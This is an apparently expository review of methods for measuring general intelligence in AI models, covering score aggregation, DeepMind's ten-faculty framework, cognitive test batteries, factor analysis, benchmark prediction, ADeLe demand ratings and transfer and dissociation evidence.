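The harmonic mean suits tasks that use each ability in turn, where the step that relies on the weakest ability takes most of the time. A driver who covers five equal stretches of road, four at 90 km/h and one at 10 km/h, averages about 35 km/h, the harmonic mean of the five speeds.

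The minimum corresponds to the strictest version of coverage, in which general intelligence contains all the specific abilities. Only the minimum guarantees a level for every ability, here 10, but it doesn't reflect anything a system can do above that level. None of the four measures *g*, which isn't defined for a single system.

Fourati applied these rules to the published component scores, using a slightly earlier total of 58% for GPT-5:

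| Model | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Average over all *p* from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 16 | 0 | 24 |

The last column is Fourati's proposed measure of coherence, a compromise between the arithmetic mean, which Fourati thinks hides serious gaps, and the harmonic mean, which is close to zero if any ability is.

GPT-5's score of 16 depends heavily on the value used in place of zeros. Its memory storage score is zero, which makes the true geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a floor of one millionth. On the current profile, which totals 57%, a floor of one millionth of full marks gives a geometric mean of about 15, while a floor of 1% gives about 39. No memory test is accurate enough to tell these two floors apart. The coherence measure has the same problem because it includes the geometric mean and similar averages.

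Fourati checks the measure against harder benchmarks. Two versions of GPT-5 scored 10% and 18% on the second ARC-AGI test, which is closer to the measure's 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because the percentages are on unrelated scales and a test of puzzle-solving can't show whether a system is balanced across ten abilities. The contest entry that has since scored 91% on the same puzzles isn't necessarily close to general intelligence.

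Fourati also argues from human psychology that abilities depend on one another, citing the positive manifold. But correlations across people don't show that one ability fails without another. Tasks provide a stronger argument, since a system that can't retain anything from one day to the next will struggle with a month-long project however well it reasons. The right rule therefore depends on the tasks, and a single number will be wrong for some of them.

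### A profile of percentiles

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind researchers, divides general intelligence into ten faculties and avoids a single score. The faculties come from research on human psychology and the brain, not from the 2023 factor analysis of 29 models that Burnell also led.

Eight of the faculties are meant as basic building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and resisting habitual responses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several basic faculties.

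Evaluators first give a system many tasks for each faculty. Each task should target a specific ability and stay secret until the test, and an independent party should check the tasks and the results. The tasks should also vary in difficulty and format, for much the same reason that Campbell and Fiske wanted each trait measured by several methods.

Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions. The sample should represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. Burnell and colleagues fault earlier proposals, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, for lacking good comparisons with human performance.

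Finally, evaluators calculate the percentage of the people the system beats on each faculty. A system below the human median on any faculty has a significant weakness. A system above the median on all ten matches at least half of the sample on each, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone.

These standards are stricter than they seem. Suppose people's scores follow a bell curve and every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, close to the figure for broad abilities in human test batteries. Only one person in eleven would then be above the median on all ten faculties, and roughly one in 100,000 would reach the 99th percentile on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. An AI system can therefore fail the median standard and still be as well-rounded as a typical adult.

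A profile still has the aggregation problem, because each of the ten percentiles combines many tasks. Perception, for example, includes seeing, hearing and understanding text. Burnell and colleagues don't settle on a method for combining the tasks. They mention a simple average and item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate ability from which questions someone answers correctly, allowing for each question's difficulty.

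They recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because people use it in that form and developers often don't disclose how its parts work. But if a system looks up historical events online, the test no longer measures its memory. The human volunteers would also need the same tools for a fair comparison.

### Overlapping faculties

The two composite faculties overlap the basic ones by design. Problem solving depends heavily on planning, reasoning and learning, so a system with poor reasoning should also score badly on problem solving. A correlation between reasoning and problem-solving scores across AI models would follow from these definitions and be weak evidence about how the models work.

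Even the eight basic faculties are hard to separate. The researchers place working memory under executive functions but say that it also involves memory, attention and sometimes reasoning. They add that psychologists often count attention control as an executive function too, and that learning and memory may be hard to test separately. They cite Kovacs and Conway, whose process overlap theory attributes *g* to this kind of overlap.

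The paper reports no test of whether the ten faculties are distinct in AI systems, and its three profiles are of hypothetical systems. If two faculties were equally strong in every model, or always rose together, a profile would list them separately but give evaluators the same information twice.

### What the Kaggle contest produced

Good tests were missing for about half of the list, so Google DeepMind held a contest on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced it in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, a blog post that accompanied the paper. Entrants had a month to design tests for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions or social cognition, and could try them on a range of leading models. Prizes totaled $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the two best entries in each of the five tracks and $25,000 for each of the four best overall.

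One of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, a test of metacognition. According to Eros Innovation's *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026), a press release from the winners' employer, GAUGE measures how accurately a model judges its own confidence and whether it declines to answer when it is unsure. The researchers tested eight models with questions on mathematics, logic and facts. A model can report that it is unsure and then answer anyway, which passes the first part and fails the second. If models often do this, metacognition may be two abilities.

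zxsimon, in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, describes entering tests of metacognition and executive functions with a partner and winning a track prize for the second. Because several teams worked on each faculty, researchers could now check whether independently written tests of, say, executive functions agree about which models are best. Neither winner's account reports such a check.

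### Three tests from neuropsychology

Haznitrama and colleagues found one large factor in a factor analysis of 156 models. They also built a smaller battery, called NeuroCognition, from three tests that psychologists use on people.

The first uses Raven's matrices, in which the solver works out the missing cell of a three-by-three grid. The researchers took 140 problems made of shapes and wrote 200 more whose cells contain strings of letters, digits and symbols.

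The second is a test of spatial working memory. A token is hidden in one of several boxes, and the player opens boxes one at a time to find it. The token then moves to a box that has not yet held it, and the search continues until every box has. The score is

share of tokens found × (1 − avoidable errors ÷ valid guesses)

where an avoidable error is, for instance, reopening a box that the player already knows to be empty.

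The third is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The player matches cards by an unstated rule, such as colour or shape, and is told only whether each match is right. After five correct matches in a row, the rule changes without warning. The score for each rule is 5 divided by the number of guesses it took, so it falls when a player sticks to an old rule.

Haznitrama and colleagues gave these tests to ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. For comparison, eleven people took the memory and card tests and nine took the matrices made of text. For the matrices made of shapes, they used a human average of 81% from an earlier study. Samples this small give only a rough idea of human performance, and nearly all the participants were in their twenties.

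The models did better on text than on images in all three tests. On the text versions, the best models matched or beat the human range. People did better with shapes than with text on matrices (81% correct versus about 44%), and format made no significant difference to their memory scores. GPT-5's memory score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when it received a written description as well as the picture, although the description added no new information.

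A low score on the image version may therefore reflect trouble reading the picture more than a lack of the ability the test is named after. The researchers separated the two kinds of failure in the memory test. Weaker models more often named boxes that didn't exist or gave unreadable answers, while stronger ones more often lost track of which boxes they had ruled out.

The answer format also affected the models' scores. When the models had to write the missing string instead of picking it from eight options, GPT-5's score on the text matrices rose from 54% to 61%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 56% to 39%. People averaged about the same in both formats. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the method affects each model differently, so a ranking from one format may not hold in the other.

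Some models also scored inconsistently across identical runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three runs of the easy memory test with images, with a standard deviation of 0.38. Google DeepMind has since tested reliability separately, and *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, 2026) introduced a set of 544 prompts for this.

### Whether the battery measures the same abilities in models

A language model doesn't remember earlier turns on its own, so the researchers included every previous move in each new prompt. This removes the need to remember, which was the hard part for people. People scored 0.90 on the memory test without a record of past moves and 0.98 with one. Several models scored near zero on the hard image version even though they had the full record. The same test seems to measure mainly memory in people but the use of available information in models.

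The researchers also ranked the test versions by difficulty for each model and each person. Two people's rankings typically correlated at 0.79. GPT-5's ranking correlated with the human one at 0.72 and Gemini 3 Pro's at 0.79, while the other eight models had correlations near zero or below. Any of those eight can reach the same total score as a person by succeeding on different versions.

A model's average on the whole battery correlated at 0.86 with its average on eleven standard benchmarks. Because only ten models were tested, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.50 to 0.97. So the battery as a whole seems to reflect the general factor.

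To check the individual tests, the researchers paired each with an outside benchmark that should need the same ability:

| Test in the battery | Outside benchmark | Correlation | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrices with images | ARC-AGI-2 | 0.87 | 6 |
| Spatial working memory, hard text version | Long HotPotQA (answering a question about a long text) | 0.43 | 10 |
| Card sorting, hard text version | LLM Task Interference (switching between tasks) | 0.24 | 10 |

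The matrices provide the best evidence for a separate ability, because they correlated strongly with ARC-AGI-2 and hardly at all with the general average. But the correlation with ARC-AGI-2 comes from six models, and its true value could be as low as 0.2. The correlations for the other two tests are compatible with zero. Haznitrama and colleagues attribute them to the outside benchmarks relying less on the same abilities. That may be right, but unrelated abilities would also produce weak correlations. Their conclusion that the battery measures distinct abilities beyond the general factor is plausible for matrices but unproven for the other two tests.

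### The dispute over borrowing human classes

The main argument for basing AI tests on human taxonomies is breadth. Popular benchmarks mostly cover text, mathematics and programming, and checking them against a list of abilities drawn up for another purpose shows what they leave out. DeepMind's researchers went through their own list and found large gaps in existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

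Testing models against a list of abilities can also reveal one that every model lacks. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage. If every model scored zero, correlations among benchmarks alone would not show that the ability was missing.

The other advantage is that evaluators can compare a model's scores with human scores, because psychologists have data from many thousands of people on tests of these abilities. A percentage on a new benchmark lacks this reference point. The comparison is less useful if evaluators have to alter a test before a model can take it, as with the memory test in NeuroCognition.

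The case against these batteries is that abilities that form separate classes in people may not do so in AI models. Psychologists derived the CHC taxonomy from differences among people, who have similar brains, grow up over similar periods and mostly learn to talk before they learn to read. AI models differ from one another in size, training data and their developers' choices. Ilić and Gignac looked for CHC classes in AI models and found none, though their results are not conclusive.

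Burnell and colleagues concede much of this. They expect that some aspects of human cognition won't matter for AI systems and that the systems will have abilities people lack. For instance, language models already receive text directly, while a person has to see, hear or touch it. They also avoid dividing memory into short-term and long-term stores, because that division describes the human brain. Hendrycks and colleagues keep the division, and short-term and long-term memory together account for 30 of the 100 points in their test.

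The two frameworks disagree in other places, although both draw on research about people:

| Ability | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | On-the-spot reasoning | Social cognition |
| Planning | On-the-spot reasoning | Executive functions |
| Working memory | A component of its own | Executive functions |
| Factual knowledge | General knowledge | Memory |
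| Reading comprehension | Reading and writing | Perception |
| Mathematics | A component of its own | Reasoning and problem solving |
| Speed | A component of its own | Measured separately, as it depends partly on hardware |

These differences matter little to someone who only wants to know what a system can do, because both lists include planning and tests based on either would detect a system that can't plan. They matter to anyone who treats the headings as ability classes. One list groups planning with reasoning and the other groups it with resisting habitual responses, and these groupings predict different correlations across AI models. Neither group of researchers has tested which prediction is right.

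## Evidence from predicting scores on unseen tasks

Prediction is a separate test of ability classes from factor analysis, which describes scores that researchers already have. If the classes are real, a model's scores on tasks in one class should predict its score on a new task in that class better than its general score does.

In the earlier example of three verbal and three spatial tests, suppose a researcher predicts scores on the mazes test from the other five. The average of the five accounts for 33% of the variance in maze scores. Using the verbal and spatial averages separately accounts for 46%, because the prediction can then give the spatial tests more weight. If all the tests correlated equally, there would be no classes, and the two predictions would be equally good.

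The advantage is smaller when the classes are less distinct. If the correlations are 0.79 within classes and 0.68 between them, as in Epoch AI's benchmark data, the two forecasts account for 67% and 72%.

### The held-out procedure

A formula with more predictors always fits known scores at least as well as a simpler version of itself, even when the extra predictors are useless. Researchers therefore test the formulas on scores that played no part in fitting them:

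1. Remove one benchmark, the target, from the table of scores.
2. Divide the models into five groups and set one group aside.
3. Fit factors to the remaining benchmarks, using only the other four groups, and find the formula that best links those factors to the target. Find a second formula that uses only each model's average score.
4. Forecast the target scores of the group set aside with both formulas, and record the errors.
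5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each of the other groups, then compare the average squared errors of the two formulas.

The researcher has to refit the factors for each group, because fitting them on all the models would make the forecasts look more accurate than they would be for a new model.

This procedure can forecast a model's score on a benchmark only if other models have already been tested on it, because fitting the formulas requires some scores on that benchmark.

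### Whether work-like benchmarks form a class

Kearns's held-out test on puzzle tasks gave no clear result. Zhu ran a more thorough test of whether "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid work, measure something that a general score misses. Four of the twelve benchmarks were economic. In GDPval, judges compare work from pairs of models on professional tasks. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks. In τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking, a model uses software tools to help a simulated user.

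The data covered 421 configurations, where a configuration is one model at one reasoning setting, but the main results come from the 96 with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Zhu fixed four hypotheses and their thresholds before the analysis. Two concerned the size of the dominant factor and its link to release date, and the other two concerned the economic benchmarks:

| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result |
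|---|---|---|
| The economic benchmarks form a class | They all load at least 0.40 on one retained factor, and less on any other | Not met |
| Several factors forecast economic scores better than the average does | The gain's 95% interval excludes zero, and most of the four benchmarks show a gain | Met with linear formulas |

File records show that Zhu saved the plan 59 minutes before capturing the data, but the public deposit came later. A public registration would have been stronger evidence that the thresholds were set before the data were captured.

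The structural test checks whether the economic benchmarks form a class. Parallel analysis kept only one factor. The first eigenvalue was 9.53 and the second was 0.91, well below the 1.57 that random data of the same size can produce. The result was the same after Zhu removed the date trend.

Zhu then extracted three factors anyway, as an exploration. All four economic benchmarks had loadings of at least 0.50 on the same factor. Two benchmarks from other categories did too, a harder version of Terminal-Bench (0.82) and a knowledge test that penalises made-up answers (0.69), so even this factor is not specific to paid work.

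For the predictive test, Zhu compared forecasts of the economic scores from five sets of information. Errors are in standard deviations of the target scores:

| Information used | Typical error | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Release date and model size | 0.74 | 46% |
| Average score on the other benchmarks | 0.47 | 77% |
| First factor only | 0.95 | 11% |
| Three factors | 0.43 | 81% |
| Three factors and facts about the model | 0.44 | 80% |

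The average score is the general-ability baseline here. The first factor is a poor substitute because, as Zhu notes, these data only weakly determine its direction.

The three factors lowered the average squared error by 0.037, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055. The gain was almost the same when Zhu kept only one configuration of each model. The gain ranged from 0.026 to 0.056 across the four benchmarks, and only the interval for τ²-Bench included zero. Predictions from two, four or five factors also beat the average.

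The advantage of the three factors depends on the type of formula. They did better than the average with both linear methods. With two methods based on decision trees, they did worse than the average on all four benchmarks, and the squared error rose by about 0.2. The tree methods were also less accurate overall, which is a reason to trust them less, but the plan had not specified which type of formula would determine the conclusion.

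The gain also appeared on the eight non-economic benchmarks, where it averaged 0.048. When Zhu held out one economic benchmark, the other three stayed among the predictors. The result therefore shows that the battery has some structure that an average misses, but it does not show that economic benchmarks add information the others lack. To test that, a researcher would have to remove all four economic benchmarks at once.

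The three factors might not correspond to ability classes. A formula with three factors could forecast better than an average even if there were only one ability, because it can give more weight to the benchmarks that measure general ability most accurately, while an average weights every benchmark equally.

### Why the two tests disagree

The structural test found one factor, but in the predictive test three numbers predicted better than one. Zhu attributes this difference to how much evidence each test requires. With only 96 configurations, a second factor has to be fairly large to pass parallel analysis. The predictive test can detect a small improvement if it recurs across models, because both formulas forecast the same models and their shared errors cancel out in the comparison.

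The example with correlations of 0.79 and 0.68 behaves the same way. With three benchmarks in each class, parallel analysis would miss the second factor, but using the two class averages separately lowers the squared error by 0.043, close to Zhu's 0.037. Zhu's two results are therefore about what one would expect from weak classes beneath a strong general factor, though other explanations are possible.

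Zhu concludes that a single index captures most of what distinguishes models, but that leaderboards should still report the benchmarks separately.

### Putting every model on one scale

A single number, a plain average, explained 77% of the variance in scores it had not included. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto introduced an early related approach, observational scaling laws, in 2024. They reduced many models' benchmark scores to a few components. Within a family of models, these components rise linearly with the logarithm of the computation used in training. They also help forecast scores on more complex tasks, including agent tasks, as long as earlier models have taken those tasks.

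Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, went further and used one number per model. Their scale joins 38 benchmarks and 179 models. Only 1,324 scores were available, about a fifth of the possible pairs, but models that never took the same benchmark can still be compared through others that overlap with both. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope:

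score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so on a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, the formula gives them scores of 17% and 93%.

The formula explained an average of 71% of the variance in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. These figures probably overstate how well the formula would predict new scores, because the same scores helped to set the scale.

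Ho and colleagues also tested the scale against models' time horizons, which were not used to build it. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people need, that it can complete at a given success rate. The researchers fitted the relationship between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models, and it explained 85% of the variance in the rest. When they used single benchmarks in place of the scale, the median for the 18 with enough data was 62%. FrontierMath reached 97%, but only about ten models had both measurements. One number built from many benchmarks therefore predicted time horizons better than most single benchmarks did, although the comparison doesn't show whether several numbers would do better.

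The formula's errors often followed a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that developers specialise. They say that one number can't fully describe a model and suggest a version with several dimensions as future work.

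These patterns matter most when choosing between leading models. The ten best models in the study were within about 0.2 units of one another, a fifth of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. On a programming task, a model's particular strengths could easily outweigh such a small difference.

### Rating what each question requires

All these methods forecast a total score, so they can't show which questions a model will get wrong. They also need other models' results. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in April 2026) introduces ADeLe, a method meant to avoid both limits. ADeLe defines the abilities in advance and rates how much of each one a question demands.

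They wrote 18 rubrics, or rating guides. Eleven cover mental abilities such as attention, verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover branches of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes, features that make it harder without requiring a different ability. A separate nineteenth rating records how hard the answer is to guess.

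Each rubric runs from 0 to 5 or more, with three sample questions for every level. A puzzle about where someone will look for a marble that was moved while they were away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Each additional level means that ten times as many people would be needed for a 95% chance that at least one answered correctly, so a level 3 question would need a sample of 1,000.

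GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which gave almost 290,000 ratings. Five people also rated a sample of the questions and then agreed on a single set of ratings. GPT-4o's ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with this agreed set.

Zhou and colleagues next gave the questions to 15 language models from OpenAI, the LLaMA family and the DeepSeek family, all from early 2025 or before. To estimate one ability of one model, they follow these steps:

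1. Select the questions on which no other demand is higher than the demand for this ability.
2. Calculate the share that the model gets right at each demand level.
3. Fit a falling S-shaped curve to these shares.
4. Read off the level at which the model has a 50% chance of success.

Llama 3.1 405B correctly answered 62% of the 3,785 questions suitable for estimating its knowledge of the natural sciences, and its estimated ability was 4.3. Repeating the hardest of these questions 500 times would have lowered the percentage to below 40%, but the ability estimate would still have been 4.3, because the share of correct answers at each difficulty level would not have changed. Unlike a factor score, the estimate also stays the same when new models appear.

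The model's profile consists of its levels on the 18 abilities. Suppose there were only four abilities, and a model's levels were 1, 2, 4 and 2. A question requires levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail despite its strength in the third ability, because the question requires level 4 in the second ability and the model has only level 2.

The profiles suggest that different abilities depend on different things. Larger models had more knowledge, while models trained to reason at length before answering were better at logical and quantitative reasoning. They were also better at understanding other minds, although only about 300 questions tested this.

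The estimates do not fully separate the abilities. A question that demands level 3 of both scientific knowledge and logic counts towards both estimates, so a model that fails only because of the logic also loses credit for knowledge. Zhou and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in supplementary material for the *Nature* version that the method depends on which demands tend to occur together in the questions.

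### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Zhou and colleagues made their main forecasts with random forests, which combine many decision trees, rather than by comparing the profile with the demands directly. They trained one forest for each model on the 19 ratings of each question and whether the model answered it correctly. The forest then estimated the model's chance of success on questions that were not in the forest's training data.

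They compared the random forest with ratings to two methods that use the question's text. One turns the words into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning and trains a random forest on those. The other fine-tunes a small LLaMA model to predict success. Fine-tuning took 300 hours on one graphics processor for each model, compared with four seconds on a laptop chip for the random forest with ratings.

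The main measure of accuracy is the chance that the method gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen question that the model gets right than to one it gets wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. These are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones:

| Questions to forecast | Demand ratings | Word meanings | Fine-tuned LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
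| Questions from unseen tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Questions from unseen benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

The ratings predict success no better than the fine-tuned model on familiar tasks, but they predict it better on unfamiliar ones. Their probabilities are also more accurate on unseen benchmarks, where they typically differ from the actual success rate by about 4 percentage points, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model.

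The advantage is smaller for some models. For OpenAI's o1, the prediction score fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on unseen benchmarks, where the fine-tuned model scored 0.70. Zhou and colleagues mainly blame a lack of variety in the questions, which leaves many combinations of demands poorly covered. They also say there are too few very hard questions to challenge the strongest models.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. This figure appears to be the score of 0.88 for predicting GPT-4o's performance on familiar tasks, which is not a percentage of correct forecasts. The score for GPT-4o was 0.85 on unseen tasks and 0.83 on unseen benchmarks.

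These results support the idea that abstract demands carry over from one benchmark to another, but they are weaker evidence for 18 separate abilities. Using only six of the 19 ratings lowered accuracy by 0.01 to 0.03 on average, and the three ratings for unusualness, length and guessing predicted scores fairly well on their own. A question's general difficulty could therefore account for much of the success. However, the ADeLe Team, which developed the method, reports that using many dimensions predicts substantially better than using one.

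### What the benchmarks turned out to measure

Most correlations between demand ratings on different scales were low or moderate. Only two were above 0.8, and both involved abstraction, the ability to build new concepts from examples. Tasks that demand abstraction often also demand logical reasoning and metacognition. Everyday knowledge and knowledge of the social sciences often correlated negatively with quantitative and logical reasoning.

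These are correlations across questions, so they can't be compared with correlations across models. A history question rarely needs physics, so demands for the two kinds of knowledge correlate negatively across questions, but models that know a lot of history can still tend to know a lot of physics.

The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks were supposed to measure with the abilities their questions demanded. For each benchmark, it divided the number of abilities in both groups by the number in at least one. The science benchmark SciBench scored highest, at 40%. Nine benchmarks scored zero, including a law school admission test and a set of questions called Reasoning.

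A zero doesn't mean that the law school test requires no logic, because a benchmark counts as measuring an ability only if its questions cover a wide range of demand levels. Many benchmarks cover a narrow range. Others require abilities their designers never mentioned. For example, a civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also requires several other abilities.

If AI benchmarks with different names all require reading, formal knowledge and logic, their scores will correlate even if those abilities are separate. Some of the general factor in factor analyses of these benchmarks may therefore come from questions that mix abilities, and tests that separate the abilities better might show more distinct classes.

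### Jagged profiles and a strong general factor

The ADeLe Team argues that factor analysis is a poor tool for AI models because it requires a stable population. Human abilities change little from one generation to the next, but AI models change every few months. The team makes the same complaint about Ho and colleagues' single scale, whose values depend on which models and benchmarks it includes. The team also considers it inconsistent to say that models have only one to three underlying abilities yet have jagged profiles.

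The first complaint is sound, since a model's factor score can change with the comparison group. The claim of inconsistency is weaker, because a strong general factor and jagged ability profiles can occur together.

Suppose a general factor accounts for 75% of the variance in each of ten benchmarks, and the other 25% is specific to each benchmark. The specific part then has a standard deviation √0.25, or 0.5, times that of the benchmark's scores. A typical model's best and worst results, relative to other models, would differ by about 1.5 standard deviations, or about 23 points if scores on each benchmark have a standard deviation of 15 points.

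A model's abilities can be very uneven even when one general factor explains all the differences between models. Suppose three models score 90%, 80% and 70% in mathematics and 20%, 10% and 0% in memory. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, so one factor accounts for all the differences between the models. Yet every model scores 70 points higher in mathematics than in memory. Factor analysis doesn't measure this gap because it compares each model's score with the average on the same test.

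The number of factors is therefore the number of ways in which the models in the sample clearly differ on the tests they took, not the number of abilities a model has. The ADeLe Team's objection does apply to reading a single dominant factor as a full description of a model, and to forecasts of single questions. A model's average accuracy gives the same chance of success for every question, so it can't predict which ones the model will get right.

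## Evidence from changing one ability at a time

All the evidence so far comes from comparing systems that already differ, which leaves open whether developers have improved one underlying ability or many at once. Researchers can help answer this with an experiment in which they raise or lower one ability in a single system and measure what happens to the others.

AI models suit such experiments better than people do, because a researcher can copy a model exactly, change one copy and compare the two. Both copies have the same size and earlier training, so these factors cannot explain a difference between them.

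### Transfer and dissociation

Transfer occurs when training one skill improves another, untrained skill. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, distinguish near transfer, between closely related skills (studying algebra helps with geometry), from far transfer, between loosely related ones (studying algebra helps with Chinese). Far transfer suggests that the two skills draw on a shared resource, or that one helps the other grow, as in the mutualism model.

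In a single dissociation, a change harms one ability and leaves another alone. A double dissociation also needs a second change that does the reverse. Suppose a researcher disables one part of a model, P, and then disables a different part, Q, in a fresh copy:

| | Grammar test | Arithmetic test |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 90% | 90% |
| Part P disabled | 50% | 88% |
| Part Q disabled | 87% | 45% |

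The result for P is a single dissociation, which is weak evidence for separate abilities. The grammar test may just need more of a resource that both tests use, so mild damage lowers the grammar score first.

The result for Q rules that out. If both tests depended on one resource, the lower grammar score after damage to P would mean that damage to P left less of the resource than damage to Q did. The arithmetic score should then be no higher after damage to P than after damage to Q, but it is 43 points higher. This argument assumes only that having more of the resource never lowers a score.

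A failure to transfer is harder to interpret, because the training may have been too short, or it may have taught tricks for the practice tasks without improving the ability those tasks require.

### Training and brain injury in people

Working memory correlates with *g*, and some psychologists have argued that practising memory tasks can raise fluid intelligence. The meta-analysis *Working memory training does not improve performance on measures of intelligence* combined 145 comparisons from 87 publications. According to *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, training improved the practised tasks by about 0.8 standard deviations and other working memory tasks by about 0.3. Gains in reasoning, verbal ability, reading comprehension and arithmetic averaged less than 0.1 standard deviations.

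Gobet and Sala reached the same result for a wider range of activities, including video games, music and chess. Across 14 meta-analyses with 21,968 participants, far transfer averaged 0.12 standard deviations. It fell to 0.00 when they kept only studies in which the control group also did something engaging and corrected for journals' preference for positive results.

This is strong evidence that a few weeks of practice on one ability doesn't raise the others. It is weaker evidence against a shared resource, since the practice may not have changed that resource. In the mutualism simulations with help of strength 0.05, raising one ability raises each of the others by only a sixth as much. A gain of 0.3 in one ability would then raise each of the others by about 0.05, which most single studies couldn't detect.

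Brain injuries lower abilities instead of raising them. Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues, in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, studied 80 patients. Scans of healthy volunteers gave them maps of two brain networks, one for language and one, the multiple-demand network, that is active during many kinds of difficult task. They worked out how much of each patient's injury fell in each network and correlated that amount with two scores. The first was the estimated change in fluid intelligence since the injury. The second was verbal fluency (listing words that begin with a given letter), after removing the part that fluid intelligence predicts. A negative correlation means that more damage went with a worse score:

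| | Fluid intelligence | Verbal fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to the multiple-demand network | −0.30 | 0.17 |
| Damage to the language network | 0.04 | −0.28 |

This is a double dissociation, but a weak one, because damage to either network explains less than 10% of the variance in the score it affects.

Researchers disagree about where fluid intelligence is located in the brain. Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022), in *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, gave Raven's matrices to 227 patients and 165 healthy people. Only patients with frontal lobe injuries did worse than the healthy group, and damage to the multiple-demand network made no difference. Just 23 of the 176 patients with scans had no damage to that network, so the comparison was lopsided, but the amount of damage didn't predict scores either. Both studies still imply that fluid reasoning depends on some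 regions far more than on others.

Researchers also disagree about whether reasoning survives the loss of language. Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015) report in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* that among people with aphasia (language loss after a brain injury), those with worse language also do much worse on Raven's matrices and card sorting. A large stroke could cause both losses, because the language and multiple-demand regions lie side by side in the frontal lobe, as Woolgar and colleagues point out. Their study left out people with obvious aphasia, so it can't settle the question.

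Individual cases can be stronger evidence. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* describes two people with severe aphasia who could not name any pictures aloud, and concludes that understanding events without words doesn't require the language network. But understanding an event is much easier than solving a hard matrix puzzle, so language could still help with difficult reasoning.

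Brain damage can also impair one part of what looks like a single ability and spare another. *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition* reviews patients who lost their memory for arithmetic facts but could still carry out procedures, and others with the opposite pattern. One patient with dementia had lost most arithmetic facts but was still outstanding at Sudoku. Dissociations therefore also occur within the CHC broad abilities, and researchers who look for finer divisions will probably find them.

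### Training a model on one subject

The AI counterpart of practice is often reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to right answers. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters that had learned only to continue text. They trained four copies, each on 5,000 problems from one subject, and tested every copy on all four subjects. The table gives the gains in percentage points:

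| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Logic training raised mathematics scores almost as much as mathematics training did, but mathematics training raised logic scores by only 9 points, compared with 77 for logic training. If transfer depended only on how much two subjects have in common, it should be about equally strong in both directions.

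Yang and colleagues suspect that the model's original training text already contained a lot of mathematics, so practice in any kind of reasoning helped the model use what it had learned. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports a similar pattern and offers the same explanation. Performance in mathematics, programming and science improved with training on other subjects, while performance in logic, simulation and questions about tables improved little. The gains in mathematics and programming were considerably smaller on the hardest benchmarks.

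Some of the transfer may come from the model learning to finish its work and state an answer in the expected form, rather than from reasoning. The science test, GPQA, has four answer options per question, so guessing would score 25%. The copies initially scored between 8% and 11%, probably because they often failed to give a usable answer. Mathematics training raised the science score to 19.6%, which is still below the score expected from guessing.

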